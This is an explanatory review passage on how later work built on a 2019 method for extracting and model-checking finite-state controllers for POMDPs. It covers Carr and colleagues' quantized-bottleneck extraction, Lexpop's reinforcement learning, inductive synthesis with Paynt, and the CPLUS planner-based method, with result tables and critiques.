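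## What did later researchers keep, criticise and replace?

Later researchers kept the basic scheme of the 2019 paper, in which a model checker verifies a proposed finite-memory controller. They changed where the memory comes from, how the network learns and what happens after a failed check.

### Extracting memory from the network

Carr and colleagues made the first change themselves in 2020, when they stopped designing the controller's memory by hand and took both the nodes and the update rule from the trained network. An LSTM stores its memory in a hidden state of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, while a controller has a fixed number of nodes. To convert the hidden state into nodes, they used a quantized bottleneck, a technique that Koul, Fern and Greydanus had published in 2019. This small additional network compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each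 to −1, 0 or 1, so the controller has at most 3^B nodes, or 27 for B = 3.

The researchers then ran the modified network on the POMDP and recorded the current combination, the action, the next observation and the next combination at every step. They used the combinations that occurred as the memory nodes and the recorded steps as the update rule. They got the action rule by querying the network for every pair of node and observation. Because of the rounding, the same node, action and observation can lead to different next nodes in different runs, but the controller keeps only one of them. This may make the controller a less accurate copy of the network, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

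If the check fails, the controller may have too few nodes to imitate the network, or the network itself may need more training. Carr and colleagues decide between the two by measuring how undecided the controller is at the critical states. They use the entropy of its action distribution μ,

H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) · log μ(a),

where the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. The entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. If the average over all critical pairs of node and state exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the network is probably guessing and gets more training data. Otherwise B goes up by one. One passage of the 2020 paper gives this rule the wrong way round, but the 2021 journal version is consistent.

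In the example with three blue states, a one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the test indicates that more memory is needed, and a two-node controller that goes up first and then down does meet the target of 0.9. The test can also mislead. The network fitted to the three training sequences goes up with probability 0.67 at the first blue state, which gives an entropy of 0.92, so the test would indicate that more data is needed. But the entropy is high because the teacher acts differently in states that look the same, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

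The table compares the hand-designed memory of 2019 with the extracted memory. The Slippery and RockSample results come from the 2021 version.

| Problem | Better if | Hand-designed memory | Extracted memory | Best competing solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5) | lower | 14.40 | 13.29 | 12.04 |
| Maze(10) | lower | 100.21 | 23.02 | out of memory |
| Grid(5) | lower | 6.62 | 5.91 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | lower | 531.05 | 35.32 | out of memory |
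| Navigation(10) | higher | 0.85 | 0.90 (0.85 in 2021) | out of memory |
| Slippery(4) | higher | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| RockSample[4,4] | higher | 17.71 | 16.11 | 18.04 |
| RockSample[5,5] | higher | 18.40 | 15.00 | 19.23 |

The gains were largest on Maze(10) and Grid(25), where the extracted controllers also had fewer nodes (5 instead of 11, and 16 instead of 24). The poor results of 2019 must therefore have come from the update rule or the training, not from a shortage of nodes.

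On Grid(25), the extracted 16-node controller was about 11% worse than a two-node controller that simply alternates between going right and going up. If the two-node controller starts in a random cell other than the goal, and stays put when it runs into a wall, it takes 2.88, 4.13 and 5.42 steps on average on Grid(3), Grid(4) and Grid(5), which are the optimal values that the competing solvers found. On Grid(25), it would take about 31.9 steps.

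The results were 10% worse than the optimum on Maze(5) and 9% worse on Grid(5), although Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of it. Their description is roughly true of the smallest problems. The improvement on Navigation(10) is also doubtful, because the 2021 version gives 0.85 instead of 0.90, with an identical run time, which would mean no improvement.

Extraction also takes time. On Navigation(5), extracting the controller and applying it to the POMDP took 26% of the run time, while verification took under 1%. On Grid(25), the whole procedure took 6,514 seconds, while the 2019 method took 622.

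### Adding the formula to the training data

In a task such as visiting A and B in turn, the network has to infer both its current location and its next destination from the same observations. In 2021, Carr and colleagues separated these two problems by combining the POMDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton, which tracks progress through the formula. Each state of the combined model pairs a POMDP state with an automaton state. The teacher plans in this larger model, and the critical states also show the stage of the task at which the strategy fails.

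This raised the success probability from 0.80 to 0.85 on Slippery(4) and from 0.89 to 0.91 on Slippery(5). It made no difference on the larger Slippery grids, where the probability was already at least 0.98. It did not help on Navigation either, because "not X until A" only requires the agent to reach a goal safely, which takes no record of earlier stages. Carr and colleagues reported about 150% extra computation time, but their figures for Slippery and Delivery show increases of 11% to 132%, averaging about 45%. They may have meant an increase to 150% of the original time.

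The 2021 paper is also more explicit about the drawback of a teacher that has full state information. The teacher uses a method called QMDP, which first computes the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s, assuming the state is fully visible. For an agent with belief b, the value of action a is then Σₛ b(s)·Q(s, a), which does not include the value of gathering information.

On RockSample, the extracted controllers received less reward than the hand-designed ones on all three instances, although both were forced to check nearby rocks in the same way. A designer who assigns one memory node to each rock already knows what the controller should remember, while a network can learn this only if its training data show that it matters.

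Carr and colleagues named deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, as the next step. They suggested starting some training episodes from critical states so that the counterexamples would still guide the learning. Carr later worked on shielding, which blocks an agent's unsafe actions.

### Replacing the teacher with reinforcement learning

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) moved to reinforcement learning in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a method called Lexpop. Jansen, a co-author of the 2019 paper, also co-authored this one. Lexpop trains a recurrent network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in a simulator that runs many copies of the POMDP in parallel. The network learns from the rewards its own actions earn, so in principle it can learn to gather information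 when doing so increases its reward. The researchers then extract a controller and verify it with Storm.

They offer two ways to extract the controller, both of which need only a record of the network's observations and actions. Alergia, an older algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches when a statistical test finds no difference in what the network does afterwards. SIG, which is new, trains a second network whose memory is always in one of a fixed number of nodes. The user chooses the number of nodes directly, whereas adding one number to the quantized bottleneck triples the maximum number of nodes. SIG also allows random memory updates.

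Hudák and colleagues credit Carr's team with first extracting controllers from recurrent networks to obtain verified strategies for POMDPs. They also criticise the team's training as "simplistic", its reliance on a teacher that solves the fully visible problem, and an extraction method that gave too little control over the controller's size. They cite the team's 2021 journal paper for both the credit and the criticisms, and cite the 2019 paper only in a list of extraction methods. The objection to the teacher applies equally to the 2019 method, but the one about size does not, because people chose the number of nodes.

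Hudák and colleagues also report, without giving a reason, that they were "unable to run" the 2021 approach, so they do not compare Lexpop directly with the methods they criticise. They compare it instead with Saynt, a leading solver that explores part of the belief space and searches for small controllers at the same time. Saynt had 30 minutes per problem, about as long as Lexpop needed for training and extraction. The table shows typical results over ten Lexpop runs, with SIG as the extraction method. Higher values are better.

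| Problem | States | Saynt | Lexpop's network (simulated) | Lexpop's controller (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
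| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Lexpop's controllers did better on five of the seven problems, including all the large ones, and about equally well on maze-10. Each had only three memory nodes, yet performed only slightly worse than the network it came from. This supports the 2019 paper's premise that a small controller can often do nearly as well as a recurrent network.

On rocks-16, Lexpop did much worse than Saynt. The network had reached only −48.17 before extraction, so extraction did not cause the poor result. Hudák and colleagues explain that Saynt benefits from its full knowledge of the model on small problems. The result also shows that removing the full-view teacher does not guarantee a good strategy.

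Hudák and colleagues say that Lexpop can handle larger POMDPs than earlier methods. Compared with those in Carr's line of work, Lexpop's problems have far more observations but not more states. The 2019 method had already produced a verified controller for a Navigation model with more than four million states, but Navigation has at most 256 observations. Lexpop's evade-n17 model has 158,000, and a controller needs a rule for each of them.

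### Feeding back the worst case

For a single POMDP, Lexpop trains the network, extracts a controller and verifies it once. It has no counterexample loop, so the result of the check does not lead to further training. Hudák and colleagues use a different form of the loop when the exact model is uncertain. They look for one controller that works for a family of POMDPs, which share their states, actions and observations but differ in their probabilities or rewards. They judge a controller by its result on the POMDP in the family where it performs worst.

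In each round, the method extracts a controller and uses the tool Paynt to find the POMDP on which that controller does worst. It adds this POMDP to the training set and continues training the network on the whole set. The counterexample is an entire model, whereas in the 2019 paper it was a set of decisions within one model.

They also tested whether this choice matters, which Carr's team had not done for critical states. On a drone problem with 3,200 possible models, they compared adding the worst POMDP with adding a random one. Adding random POMDPs made training unstable and left a large gap between the network's results on its training set and the controller's result on the worst model. Adding the worst POMDP made training steadier and produced a considerably better controller. This is good evidence for choosing the worst model in a family, but it does not show that starting from critical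 states helps within a single model.

The robust version of Lexpop did worse than rfPG, an earlier method for such families, on some of the small problems but far better on the largest. On the drone problem, Lexpop's controllers typically reached a worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for rfPG's. Part of that gap may come from the controllers' memory, because Hudák and colleagues had to limit rfPG to a single memory node on this problem so that it could finish a round. Their code is publicly available.

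### Searching without a neural network

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) dropped the neural network in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* and searched directly through the possible controllers. They considered only deterministic controllers, which choose one action and one next node for each pair of node and observation, but the number of candidates still grows very quickly. With four actions, six observations and two nodes, there are 12 pairs with 8 options each, or 8¹² (about 69 billion) controllers.

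To avoid checking every controller in a set one by one, Andriushchenko and colleagues first let the agent act differently in states that look alike. This turns the problem into an MDP, which is easy to solve. If even the best strategy for this MDP misses the target, no controller in the set can meet it, so they discard the whole set. If the best strategy meets the target and treats states that look alike in the same way, it is already a valid controller. Otherwise, they split the set and continue.

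They also use counterexamples to narrow the search. When a controller fails, the check identifies a conflict, a part of the controller that is enough to violate the specification whatever the rest looks like. The search can then skip every other controller with the same part. In the example above, a conflict involving three of the 12 choices would rule out 8⁹, or about 134 million, controllers at once. The critical decisions of the 2019 paper could not rule out strategies in this way, because a strategy can contain them and still meet the specification.

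The search adds memory only where it is needed. In one small maze, the best full-view strategy acts inconsistently at two of the six observations, so only those two are obvious candidates for extra memory. However, deterministic controllers cannot randomise to make up for missing memory.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed earlier searches based on integer programming and was competitive with solvers that explore beliefs. On several problems, it found small controllers that improved on the best known results. Unlike the 2019 method, it can also show that no controller of a given size meets a target, if it can rule out every controller of that size.

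### Learning a controller from a planner

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, May 2026) presents CPLUS, a method closer in approach to the 2019 loop. CPLUS also learns from a teacher and uses failed checks to decide what to learn next, but its teacher is DESPOT, a planner that simulates possible futures and observes only what the agent observes. CPLUS queries DESPOT for the action to take after particular histories and builds a controller from the answers. Histories share a memory node as long as the answers recorded so far give no reason to separate them.

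Storm then checks the controller. If the controller is not safe enough, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability is high enough to prove the failure. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where the controller and the planner would act differently. Such a point shows that the controller has merged histories that it should keep apart, so CPLUS adds memory to separate them.

In one example, a robot must stay within a grid and avoid bad cells with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The first controller learned only to go right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, far above the permitted 0.3. After this counterexample, CPLUS learns a four-node controller that goes right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells. The new controller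 stays safe with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so it passes the check.

CPLUS has a stronger guarantee than the 2019 method. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS will eventually find a controller that passes if the planner's own strategy is safe enough, with a small margin, and needs only finite memory. They also prove that if any strategy exceeds a given safety threshold, some controller with finite memory does too. However, nobody can tell in advance whether the planner's strategy is good enough, and if it isn't, CPLUS can fail or run forever.

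The experiments were much smaller than those of 2019, and most had at most a few hundred states. CPLUS did best where a controller needs a lot of memory. In one task, a robot has to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while Paynt, whose search follows the approach of Andriushchenko and colleagues, found none in ten minutes. On random grids where one node was enough, Paynt took about a hundredth of a second or less and CPLUS took several seconds. With a safety threshold of 0.5, Paynt solved four of the five 20 × 20 grids and CPLUS solved none.

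On every problem in the main results that CPLUS solved, either Paynt or Storm's own belief-based solver reached the threshold faster. CPLUS can still be useful when Storm's solution is too large to use. On one card game, it reduced a strategy based on 2,526 beliefs to a controller with 108 nodes. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose code is public, recommend CPLUS as one of several methods to try, but note that it has trouble with problems that have many observations. None of the problems in their main results had more than 66, so it is unclear how CPLUS would perform on Navigation, which has 256.

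Chakraborty and colleagues mention the 2021 paper by Carr's team only briefly, as an approach that extracts controllers from recurrent networks without formal guarantees. The networks do lack such guarantees, but Carr's team verified the extracted controllers with a model checker, as CPLUS does.
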